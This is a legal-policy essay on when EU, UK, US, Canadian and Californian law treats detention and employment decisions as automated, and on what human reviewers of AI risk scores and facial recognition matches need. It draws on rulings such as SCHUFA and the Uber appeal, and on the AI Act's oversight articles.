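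Defence experts can find faults in a program when they have access to its code. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's forensic laboratory to hand over the code of its own DNA program. A defence expert found that the program left some data out of its calculations without alerting the user, although the laboratory defended its results.

Access to the code alone would not help everyone, however. Code can show that a program averages earnings over a quarter, but not that a clerk recorded one man's missed appointments under another man with the same name. To find that error, the second man needs the records and their history, including where each entry came from and who changed it.

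In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) published a draft Rule 707 that would require anyone offering machine output at trial without an expert witness to meet the standard for expert testimony, which calls for sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. Litigators have warned that judges already accept AI evidence at face value, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. But in May 2026 the committee recommended no action for now and kept a revised draft for further study, as its chair, Furman (2026), explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

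Even if the judiciary adopts Rule 707, it will not apply to most of the decisions described here, because the federal rules of evidence do not cover arrest warrants, bail or sentencing.

Judges can sometimes be strict about machine evidence without a new rule. In *Abbott v MOD*, a 2026 English civil case, the court gave no weight to expert evidence from an AI tool because nobody could examine how the tool had reached its results, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI Use* (2026). The law firm adds that the court did not analyse the point in depth.

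### Notice, disclosure and time

In most of these cases, the accused person had, or could have got, the evidence that nobody handling the case had seen, such as a payslip, a phone's location history or a bank statement. But accused people need to know what the machine's output was before they can use that evidence. A defendant who hears only that a witness identified him will attack the witness's memory, but if he knows that software selected his photograph, he can ask who else was in the search results and why the police stopped at him. European law gives some people a right to an explanation, but American police often leave facial recognition out of their reports.

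To challenge a program's output, a subpostmaster also needs material that only the prosecution holds, and software may soon help to select it. In July 2026 the Home Office announced, in *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, that police in England and Wales would use AI to review and summarise evidence. Prosecutors must disclose material that could help the defence, but an average fraud case now contains over four million documents, too many for anyone to read. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* gives the example of a program that searches for words like "fraud" and "scheme" and misses an innocuous email that would support the accused. Human reviewers miss such emails too, but a barrister can ask an officer why he thought an email irrelevant, whereas a program's ranking may depend on design choices that its maker keeps secret and the police do not understand.

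Disclosed code also takes effort to review. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and its developer estimated that one person would need more than eight years to read them. A lawyer with a legal aid budget will need an expert, and a client in custody has a strong reason not to wait for one.

In 2019, a man fled from police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, and Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail because of a facial recognition match. Parks had a receipt showing that he was about thirty miles away when the man fled. He still considered pleading guilty, because he had earlier convictions and expected a long sentence if he lost at trial. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

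## When the law treats a decision as automated

An accused person can challenge a machine's output more easily if the authority must tell him about it and let him contest it. EU and UK data protection law imposes such duties, and US federal policy requires extra safeguards for some government AI. But these protections apply only when software plays a large enough part in the decision. An authority can try to avoid them by pointing to the official who approved the result, and some laws make this much easier than others.

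### Two European rules with the same key phrase

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Only the last exception is likely to matter in detention, because a detainee has no contract with the detaining authority and has little freedom to refuse consent.

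Palmiotto traces the rule on "solely" automated decisions to a 1995 directive and to the fear that full automation would harm human dignity and let officials give up responsibility. The word "solely" describes a machine that acts alone, but most public systems advise an official. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, the algorithm did not make the decisions, yet thousands of families fell into debt and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care.

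Police, prosecutors and prisons mostly come under a different law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive. It applies when a public authority uses personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, to carry out criminal penalties or to protect public security. The Directive therefore covers a police force that scores a suspect before deciding on custody, but the GDPR applies when the same force scores its own staff for promotion.

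Immigration detention can fall under either the GDPR or the Directive. According to Palmiotto, the GDPR generally covers migration and asylum, but the Directive applies when an authority uses the software for law enforcement. It is harder to tell which law applies when a government treats migrants as a security threat. The GDPR would probably cover the man with the namesake, because the authority is holding him in case he absconds. If police were holding him on suspicion of forging a passport, the Directive would apply.

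Article 11 of the Directive uses the same phrase, "based solely on automated processing". It requires EU countries to prohibit such decisions when they have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect the person, unless the law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Article 11 is stricter than the GDPR in that it has no exception for consent or contracts.

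Under the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the Directive does not include this in its list of what a person can ask to see. The list does include the person's data and any available information about its origin, although countries may restrict access to protect an investigation.

The detained man might gain more from seeing his data than from an explanation of the scoring. If he learned that his file contained two missed appointments, and which reporting centre had recorded them, he could say that he was never due there. His right to see the data and the authority's duty under both laws to keep personal data accurate apply whether or not the decision was automated. An official's signature can therefore help an authority avoid mainly the special rules on automated decisions, while these protections remain in place.

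### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in a case about credit. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its clients made the decisions, much as the Home Office had said about its visa tool.

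In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that a credit score could itself be the automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA had produced the score automatically, and the score significantly affected the woman it rated because lenders "draw strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

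The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the customer no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

On the older view, a court would look for human involvement at the moment a loan was refused, and would find a bank employee. After SCHUFA, the automated decision may already have happened when the employee opens the file, so how carefully she reads it matters less. This reasoning seems to fit risk scores for detention well. A high score can put someone in a cell, which is more serious than being refused a loan, and officials may follow the score as regularly as lenders do.

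Measuring a rating's influence requires comparing how often an authority detains people rated high-risk and people rated low-risk. Suppose it detains 96 of every 100 people rated high-risk. If it also detains 92 of every 100 rated low-risk, the rating changes few outcomes. If it detains only 10 of every 100 rated low-risk, the rating comes close to being the decision. ICE's New York office in 2018 resembled the first case, since it detained nearly everyone its tool rated low-risk. A lawyer who wants to rely on SCHUFA would need the figures for both groups and some reason to think that the rating caused the difference, because people with high ratings usually have worse records too.

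SCHUFA remains relevant when an immigration authority builds its own scoring system, although the case concerned three parties (the agency, the bank and the customer). The CJEU based its broad reading of "decision" first on the wording of Article 22, which is the same however many parties there are. An authority could also avoid the rule just as easily by having one office produce the score and another sign the order. A government could fairly object that the CJEU referred to the three-party arrangement when it explained the gap in protection, whereas an authority that uses its own system both holds the explanation and makes the decision, so the detainee knows whom to ask.

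SCHUFA probably covers a detention score that comes from a private company or another agency, if officials let it largely determine the outcome. It may well cover an authority's own score too, but that is less certain. Whether the ruling applies under the Law Enforcement Directive is less certain still. The Directive uses the same phrase about automated processing, but the judges relied partly on the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic, which the Directive does not list.

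Even if a detainee wins this argument, the authority does not have to release him. A legislature can authorise automated decisions if it adds safeguards. The CJEU said that, under the GDPR, these must include sound statistical methods, measures to correct inaccuracies, and the person's right to obtain human intervention, give his point of view and challenge the decision.

The right to human intervention may give a detainee very little protection. If the law treats the officer's decision as automated because she only repeated the score, the authority could give the same file to a second officer, who would find the same two missed appointments. The right to give his point of view would help the detainee far more, because he could say that the appointments were not his. Article 11 lists human intervention as the only minimum safeguard, but a court could still find that "appropriate safeguards"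 for someone in custody must include a hearing.

The ruling also helps detainees because the CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A right that detainees had to claim would often be useless, since they may not know that software rated them.

The European Commission has proposed amending that part of Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data rules. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains a compromise text from the member states' side that kept the prohibition. The member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the whole package, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, but talks with the European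 Parliament cannot begin until Parliament agrees its own. Until the two sides pass an amendment, Article 22 applies as the CJEU interpreted it.

### Symbolic review at Uber

SCHUFA leaves open what happens when somebody does look at the case. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with this in April 2023, in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the processes the court counted as automated decisions included assigning rides, calculating prices, scoring drivers for the probability of fraud, and deactivating their accounts on suspicion of fraud.

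Uber argued that its staff had examined the fraud cases before drivers lost their accounts. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges did not, because Uber had not shown that its employees played much more than a symbolic part in the process. An authority that relies on the same defence would have to expect questions about what its reviewers did, since proving that it employed some would not be enough.

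In a later decision, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the fine to the "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. The conduct took place from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal. Uber says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them, according to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026).

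The fine is less useful to a detainee than the 2023 ruling, though it drew much more attention. It confirms that a company may not leave such decisions entirely to software, but an official nearly always signs detention decisions. The appeal court's reasoning is more relevant to detainees because it concerned people who were present but may have had no real influence on the decision.

That reasoning should carry over to state coercion in one respect. A purely symbolic review should not count for a police force if it doesn't count for Uber, because Article 22 makes no distinction between companies and public authorities, and Article 11 uses the same phrase. Detention also clearly has a legal effect.

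The rest of the Uber ruling is harder to apply to detention by a state. A Dutch appeal court cannot bind courts in other countries. A state, unlike Uber, can pass a law authorising automated decisions. An immigration officer also usually has a legal duty to consider whether detention is justified, so on paper her review looks less symbolic than a company employee's. The detained man's officer read the whole file and had the power to refuse. A court might reasonably find that she did a real review, even though she could not have discovered the mistake from the file.

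Other areas of law do not require a decision to be "solely" automated. Biber quotes a 2020 judgment in which the Hague District Court cited an advisory opinion on self-learning systems. According to that opinion, an authority that even *partially* bases its actions on such a system cannot properly justify them, because its staff do not understand why the system found a link. This argument might help a detainee more than Article 22, because the authority cannot rebut it just by showing that an official took part. The EU's AI Act also regulates high-risk systems whether or not a human makes the final decision.

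### "No meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. They define a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

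The word "meaningful" should stop an authority from relying on a signature alone. But the Act also weakened the protections that apply when a decision counts as automated. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions, with a few exceptions. The new rule generally allows them if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

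SCHUFA is of limited help in Britain. The CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it. The Act also refers to human involvement "in the taking of the decision", so it is natural to look at the officer instead of the score. A lawyer could still argue that the score was the real decision, but she would have to persuade a British court to adopt the CJEU's reasoning.

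Separate rules apply when police, prosecutors, prisons and other authorities process data for law enforcement. The definition of meaningful involvement is the same, but the decision must have an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect on the person. The usual safeguards also apply, but an authority may withhold them where necessary for a listed reason, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation or prejudicing the detection of crime, or to protect public security. The authority must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

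There are good reasons for such an exemption. If software flags a bank account as part of a live fraud, the police may not want to warn the owner and invite comments before they act. The exemption also doesn't allow software to arrest anyone by itself, because other legislation requires a constable to have reasonable grounds for suspicion.

The affected person may not know that there is anything to answer. Suppose an automated check finds that a man on licence from prison has broken a condition, and the authority restricts his movements without telling him why. An official later reconsiders the restriction using the same records. The man could have explained that his tracker was faulty, but nobody asked him. The authority will probably describe the official's involvement as meaningful because she had the power and time to reconsider the restriction, but by then he had already spent two days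 under it.

The Act also lets the Secretary of State decide by regulation whether there is meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. A minister could use this power to protect people by ruling that one-click approval never counts, but could also rule that a certain procedure always counts, however little the reviewer can find out.

The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection predates the Act, and the regulator put it under review when the Act passed. The guidance requires reviewers to play an active part and to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take other factors into account. The detention officer could consider all the input data and still miss the namesake. The "other factors" are more promising, because they could include what the man tells her.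 But the guidance does not specify how far a reviewer must go to find them.

### "A principal basis" in the United States

The American test depends on how much an official relies on the software. M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum on government AI from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

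The safeguards are useful to an affected person. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) lists assessments of the system's effect on privacy and civil rights, adequate staff training, a chance for people to appeal, and a way for the public to comment. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them. Froude is a research analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal organisation, and wrote in a personal capacity.

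On paper this test is easier to meet than the European one. The European test requires a decision "based solely" on software, while this one requires only that the software be "a principal basis", which can be one of several. If an officer gives a risk score 60 per cent of the weight and her own reading of the file 40 per cent, the score is a principal basis for her decision but not the only one.

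The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has applied the test more narrowly. The memorandum presumes that certain kinds of AI are high-impact. According to Froude, DHS reported in its latest inventory of AI uses that several of its tools in these categories were not high-impact, because it did not *fully* rely on their outputs when making decisions or taking action. But an official can give an output great weight without fully relying on it. If full reliance were necessary, almost any human review would keep a tool from counting as high-impact, and the word "principal" would have no purpose.

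One of the tools is a surveillance tower made by Anduril. Its software detects people, vehicles and animals near the border, assesses whether an object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. Froude quotes DHS as saying that it left the tower off the high-impact list because the software "merely alerts to the presence" of things it is trained to recognise.

DHS's argument has some merit, because an alert that someone is walking through the desert doesn't show whether he has broken the law. Agents can see whether he is there, and any arrest should depend on what they learn when they speak to him. If a cow triggers the alert, the patrol wastes time but nobody is detained.

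Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the software determines where they go. Unlike binoculars, it also filters out some of what it detects. She argues that the alert is therefore a principal basis for sending armed officers, and that even an encounter with them can have a significant effect on a migrant. Her argument is persuasive for the patrol, because the memorandum covers "actions" as well as decisions. It is weaker for a later arrest, where the agents have evidence of their own. DHS seems to have considered the alert's content but overlooked the actions agents take because of it.

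She argues more generally that people cannot review an AI's output independently because they cannot unsee it. Experiments show that a machine's answer influences people, but the size of the effect varies, and Allegheny County's call workers often resisted wrong scores. If any influence made an output a principal basis, nearly every tool an official looks at would be high-impact. It would be more practical to ask what the official would have done without the output. Without an alert, the agents often would not have gone to that place.

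Froude makes the same complaint about ELITE, an app that ICE agents use to map potential deportation targets in an area. Here too, the choice of whom to look for comes before any human review of a particular person.

### One detention case under every test

Suppose the immigration authority built its own system, which rates the man with the namesake as high-risk and recommends detention. The officer reads the file for four minutes, does not speak to him and confirms the detention. Her office detains 96 per cent of people with high ratings and releases most people with low ones. The table shows how he would probably fare under each test. In two rows, police are instead holding him for a suspected crime.

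| Test | What the answer depends on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | Whether a human took part | Not automated, because the officer confirmed it |
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | Whether officers draw strongly on the rating | Probably automated, but the authority could argue that SCHUFA covers only scores from outside bodies |
| Article 22 after the Amsterdam ruling | Whether her review was more than symbolic | Uncertain: she read the file and could refuse, but took four minutes and checked nothing outside it |
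| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 (police case) | The same phrase as in Article 22 | Similar arguments, with weaker support for applying SCHUFA |
| UK general rules | Whether her involvement was meaningful | Uncertain, for much the same reasons as under the Amsterdam ruling |
| UK law enforcement rules (police case) | The same, and whether the exemption applies | Uncertain, and police might be able to withhold the safeguards until they reconsider |
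| M-25-21 | Whether the rating was a principal basis | High-impact on the ordinary meaning of the words, but probably not if the agency requires full reliance |

The man's best argument comes from SCHUFA, because it depends on a pattern across many cases, so he doesn't have to prove what the officer was thinking during those four minutes. But he would need the authority's figures, which he is unlikely to have in a detention centre. The other European and British tests depend more on what this officer did, and she can truthfully say that she read everything.

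Now suppose she telephones him. He tells her the appointments were not his, but she checks the file again, sees his name beside both and decides he is lying. She has spent twenty minutes on the case and heard his side, so her involvement is much more likely to count as meaningful under the UK rules. If it does, the authority no longer owes him the safeguards for automated decisions, including the right under those rules to contest the result. He is still in detention because of another man's appointments. He can ask to see his data and have it corrected, since those rights do not depend on how much the officer did.

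## What the law requires a human overseer to have

Whether or not the law treats a decision as automated, the officer who makes it needs authority to refuse the system's determination, competence to judge it, enough time to review it, an understanding of the system, and access to evidence that did not come from the system. Lawmakers have written a good deal about authority, competence and understanding. They seldom mention time, and they almost never require access to outside evidence, which the officer with the namesake's file lacked.

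### The AI Act and its delayed start

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules on human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for policing, migration, asylum, border control and the courts. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. An authority therefore can't avoid these rules by pointing to the officer who signed the decision, though it might avoid the data protection rules on "solely" automated decisions that way. The guidelines will not be binding, but regulators are expected to use them as a benchmark, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026).

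The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect six days earlier (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (Leaseurope, 2026). Software that rates detainees or suspects would normally be a stand-alone system. For systems already in use, the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

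The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which will tell developers how to comply. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) found in May that most were still in preparation. The three available drafts covered risk management, cybersecurity and quality management.

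Software that only assembles the case file may fall outside the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) lets a developer conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. The Act's preamble lists searching files, linking data to other sources and translating documents as examples. But linking data could have put another man's missed appointments in the detained man's file. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that developers make this assessment themselves, without a regulator checking it first.

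A system in these fields that profiles people is always high-risk, which narrows the gap. The Commission's draft also treats connected systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, so a program that feeds records into a risk rating is probably covered. It is less clear whether a separate program that only summarises documents for the officer is covered, although its omissions could mislead her just as badly.

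### Authority, competence and time

The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, usually the developer, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page includes the ability to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support".

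A reject button gives the detention officer formal authority to overrule the system, but she may still be afraid to use it. "Authority" in Article 26 of the EU AI Act could include protection from blame for a reasonable override, but the Act doesn't say so. It has no specific rule against alerts that flag when an officer departs from the system's recommendation, or against demanding written reasons only from officers who disagree with it.

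Sometimes the people who notice a problem have no formal authority. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that Ofqual had set up an external advisory group that had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Canada requires a human to make the final decision more directly. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, sorts systems into four levels by how serious and reversible their effects are. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels. Staff at those higher levels also need training and documentation on how the system works. A detention tool should be at one of the higher levels because its effects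 are serious and irreversible. But the directive would not require the officer to consult anything outside the system before deciding.

The 2026 amendment weakened the AI Act's general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. Now they have to take measures that support its development. Lawmakers thought the stricter duty was unsuitable for some organisations and burdensome for small ones. Those reasons are weaker for a police force than for a small shop. Article 26 separately requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, and that requirement matters more for detention.

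Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions time. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes a manageable number of cases, since an officer with forty files a day can hardly oversee them effectively. In guidance on meaningful human intervention, published for consultation in March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority explicitly warned that time pressure or an unclear interface can affect a reviewer's decision. It asked organisations to consider the people involved, the technology and its design, the decision process and its governance.

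The Dutch guidance explains how to comply with data protection law but isn't itself law. It builds on European guidelines under which reviewers should consider all the relevant data. The man's account of his appointments is relevant, but an officer who doesn't know the file is wrong may see no reason to ask him for it.

### Understanding the system and one's own bias

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, but question how enforceable it is.

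The Act places this duty on the provider, but the deployer controls many of the causes of automation bias. A provider can write a warning and design a clearer screen, but it can't give the officer fewer files, let her rest or change how her manager treats mistakes. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, so Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together and require deployers to deal with the causes they control. This reading makes sense of the Act, but a deployer could reply that lawmakers would have written the duty into Article 26 if they had wanted it.

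Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't comply with Article 14 merely by adding a line to the manual telling officers that people tend to trust computers too much. Their reason is that the article requires *effective* oversight, and a provider that never tests its warning can't know whether it works.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the same choice between a checklist and an experiment. One item on its sample checklist is whether someone has made the overseer aware of her tendency to overtrust AI. An auditor could tick that box after the detention officer watched a ten-minute video. An experiment would show whether she catches more errors afterwards. Skitka's students, for example, followed fewer wrong instructions after training but missed just as many of the problems the aid failed to flag.

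Proving a breach in a particular case would be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single bad decision rarely shows automation bias, because a careful person can make the same mistake. Suppose the letters in the files are so ambiguous that even careful officers would wrongly confirm half of the detentions. One wrong confirmation would then be no evidence of bias. Ten in a row would be strong evidence, because a careful officer would do that only about once in a thousand times. But the detainee's lawyer would need access to ten people's files and proof that all ten decisions were wrong.

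Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose developer treats it as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of another's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. The overseer may still reasonably judge the selection fair, so accepting it does not prove that she is biased. Decisions about mercy in detention raise the same difficulty.

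For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists as expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials, the working conditions and when officers opened and closed files. They suggest that the technical standards should refer to the latest research, so that developers have to keep up with it. That would give courts something more specific to apply than the word "aware", but the standards are already late.

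The clause also warns only against relying too much on a system, not against wrongly ignoring it. Laux and Ruschemeier think lawmakers may have preferred human errors to errors that shift power to machines. That preference protects a person whom the system recommends detaining, but not one whom it recommends releasing. Most of ICE's early overrides made the outcome stricter, and an officer who is fully aware of automation bias can still reject a sound recommendation to release someone.

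Nor would perfect compliance with the clause help the officer discover the namesake, because it gives her no other source to check.

### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the significant consequences of an incorrect match as the reason.

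However, the last sentence of Article 14 allows an exception for "law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum" where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A wrong match is most likely to lead to detention in these fields. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a small border post may have only one trained officer at night, and police looking for an armed man may not be able to wait. But lawmakers could have covered such cases without letting governments exempt whole areas of work.

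Where the rule does apply, the two people do not have to look at different evidence. Both may compare the same two photographs, which the software paired because they look alike. Under the preamble, recording the two checks in the system's log may be enough. The log would then show that two officers confirmed the match, but not whether either of them looked for evidence against it.

Article 26 comes a little closer to requiring other evidence. When police use facial recognition on recorded images, they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely" on the output. But a photo line-up held right after the search might count as the additional evidence, even though the match determines whose photograph the witness sees. Detroit's settlement prevents this by requiring independent evidence before the line-up.

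### Logs and explanations

An affected person can sometimes supply the missing evidence, but only if he knows what the authority relied on. The AI Act helps with this through logs and a right to an explanation.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Logs of remote biometric identification must include the database searched, the input that produced the match and the people who verified it. But the Act gives the affected person no general right to see the log, and after six months the authority may have deleted it. Article 26 also requires only that input data under the deployer's control be "relevant and sufficiently representative", and a missed appointment is relevant to absconding even if the record belongs to another man. The detained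 man would have to rely on data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate.

Article 86 gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers most high-risk systems that are not part of products, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right still applies when an officer signs off on it. Other EU or national law can restrict the right, which could allow exceptions in policing. Because the right applies only to high-risk systems, it is unlikely to help many people before December 2027.

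In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how automated decisions must be explained. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the company responsible for the score must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Sending a complex formula would not be enough. One way to meet the requirement might be to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

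That kind of explanation would help the detained man. If the authority told him that he would have had a medium rating without the two missed appointments, he would know which fact to contest. He could not learn this from a page of formulas or a general statement that the system uses "compliance history".

The Court also limited the use of trade secrecy. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal its secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then balances the two sides' interests. In *Loomis*, by contrast, neither the defendant nor the judge could see how the score worked. The Court's ruling interprets the GDPR's provision on automated decisions, so it does not directly cover policing. Other authorities could try to avoid it by arguing that an officer made the decision.

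Even a good explanation usually comes after the decision. Article 86 sets no deadline for giving one and does not require the officer to reconsider after hearing the man's reply. He may not get an accurate account of the mistake until his third week of detention, and may then need a lawyer to have it corrected.

### Air passengers and the limits of self-learning systems

In 2022 the Court of Justice examined a system that requires human review before any action. Under EU law, airlines send passengers' booking details to a special unit in each country, which compares them with databases and with criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals. When the software reports a match, a member of the unit must review it individually "by non-automated means" before passing it to the police or another authority.

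Figures before the Court in *Ligue des droits humains* show why this review mattered. Reviewers had found that at least five out of six people identified automatically in 2018 and 2019 were wrongly identified, so they evidently had information that contradicted many of the matches. The figure counts only the errors they discovered. A match based on a mistake that also appeared in their own records would have been counted as correct.

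The Court required each unit to have clear and objective criteria that help its human reviewers decide whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime, and whether the automated process discriminated. Each unit must also document its reviews so that others can check that they were lawful. The authorities that receive a match must, where appropriate, prefer the result of the human review to the software's.

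Two other requirements address one-sided evidence. The software's criteria must take account of circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. The software for the detained man's file would therefore have to search for explanations as well as missed appointments. If the person challenges a decision in court, the judge and the person must be able to examine the evidence and the criteria, except where this would threaten state security.

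The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight they give them, without human intervention or review. It relied partly on the wording of the passenger data law, which requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". It also reasoned that people might be unable to work out why such a system had produced a match. The individual review could then become pointless, and passengers could lose the chance to challenge the result effectively, especially if they suspected discrimination.

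This reasoning is relevant to detention software, but the ruling does not ban all machine learning. A government could argue that a trained model's criteria are pre-determined if the model no longer changes once officers start using it. Such a model may still be as hard to understand as one that keeps learning, so the Court's concern about opacity would remain. Other laws on detention may not require pre-determined criteria.

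The ruling comes closer than the AI Act to giving reviewers what they need, because it provides standards for their decisions and requires software to look for innocent explanations. But it does not specify which outside records a reviewer must check. If a passport number is wrong, the reviewer may apply the standards correctly to the wrong passenger.

### California's duty to corroborate

California has gone further in one respect, but for employees rather than detainees. The governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and from 1 July 2027 it will apply to private and public employers that use automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. Before the signing, Senator Jerry McNerney's office said it would be the first such law in the United States (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026).

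The five sources of duties give reviewers different things.

| Source | Authority | Competence | Time | Understanding | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Power to override | Required | Not mentioned, but perhaps part of "support" | Required | No general duty |
| Passenger data ruling | Human result preferred where appropriate | Objective review criteria | Not specified | Opaque self-learning systems excluded | Not specified |
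| Dutch guidance | Expected | Expected | Warns about time pressure | Expected | All relevant data, without a set source |
| Canadian directive | Human decides at the two higher levels | Training at those levels | Not specified | Documentation | Not required |
| SB 947 | Employer may not use output the reviewer finds inaccurate | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Optional |

SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system (ADS) for these decisions. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the human may do so "using data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other relevant information, which can include personnel files, an employee's work or interviews with witnesses.

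The word "or" makes outside evidence optional. Suppose a supermarket's software records another employee's two late arrivals under a cashier's name and recommends dismissing her. Her manager opens the time records, sees two late arrivals and confirms the recommendation. He can claim to have corroborated the output because he used the data that produced it. Rechecking the data would reveal a calculation error, such as one late arrival counted twice, but not an error in the data.

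Earlier versions of the bill required more. The duty first applied whenever an employer used a system to *assist* with such a decision, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A later analysis for the Legislature shows that lawmakers narrowed the duty to cases where the employer relied primarily on the system, but still required a human reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation". The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they then replaced that requirement with the duty to corroborate.

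The original wording would have been better for the cashier, but it also let the reviewer use personnel files, which might contain the same incorrect records of late arrivals. Employers could fairly object that a full investigation is excessive for a minor warning, so the law could have required one only for dismissals, where a mistake means someone loses their job.

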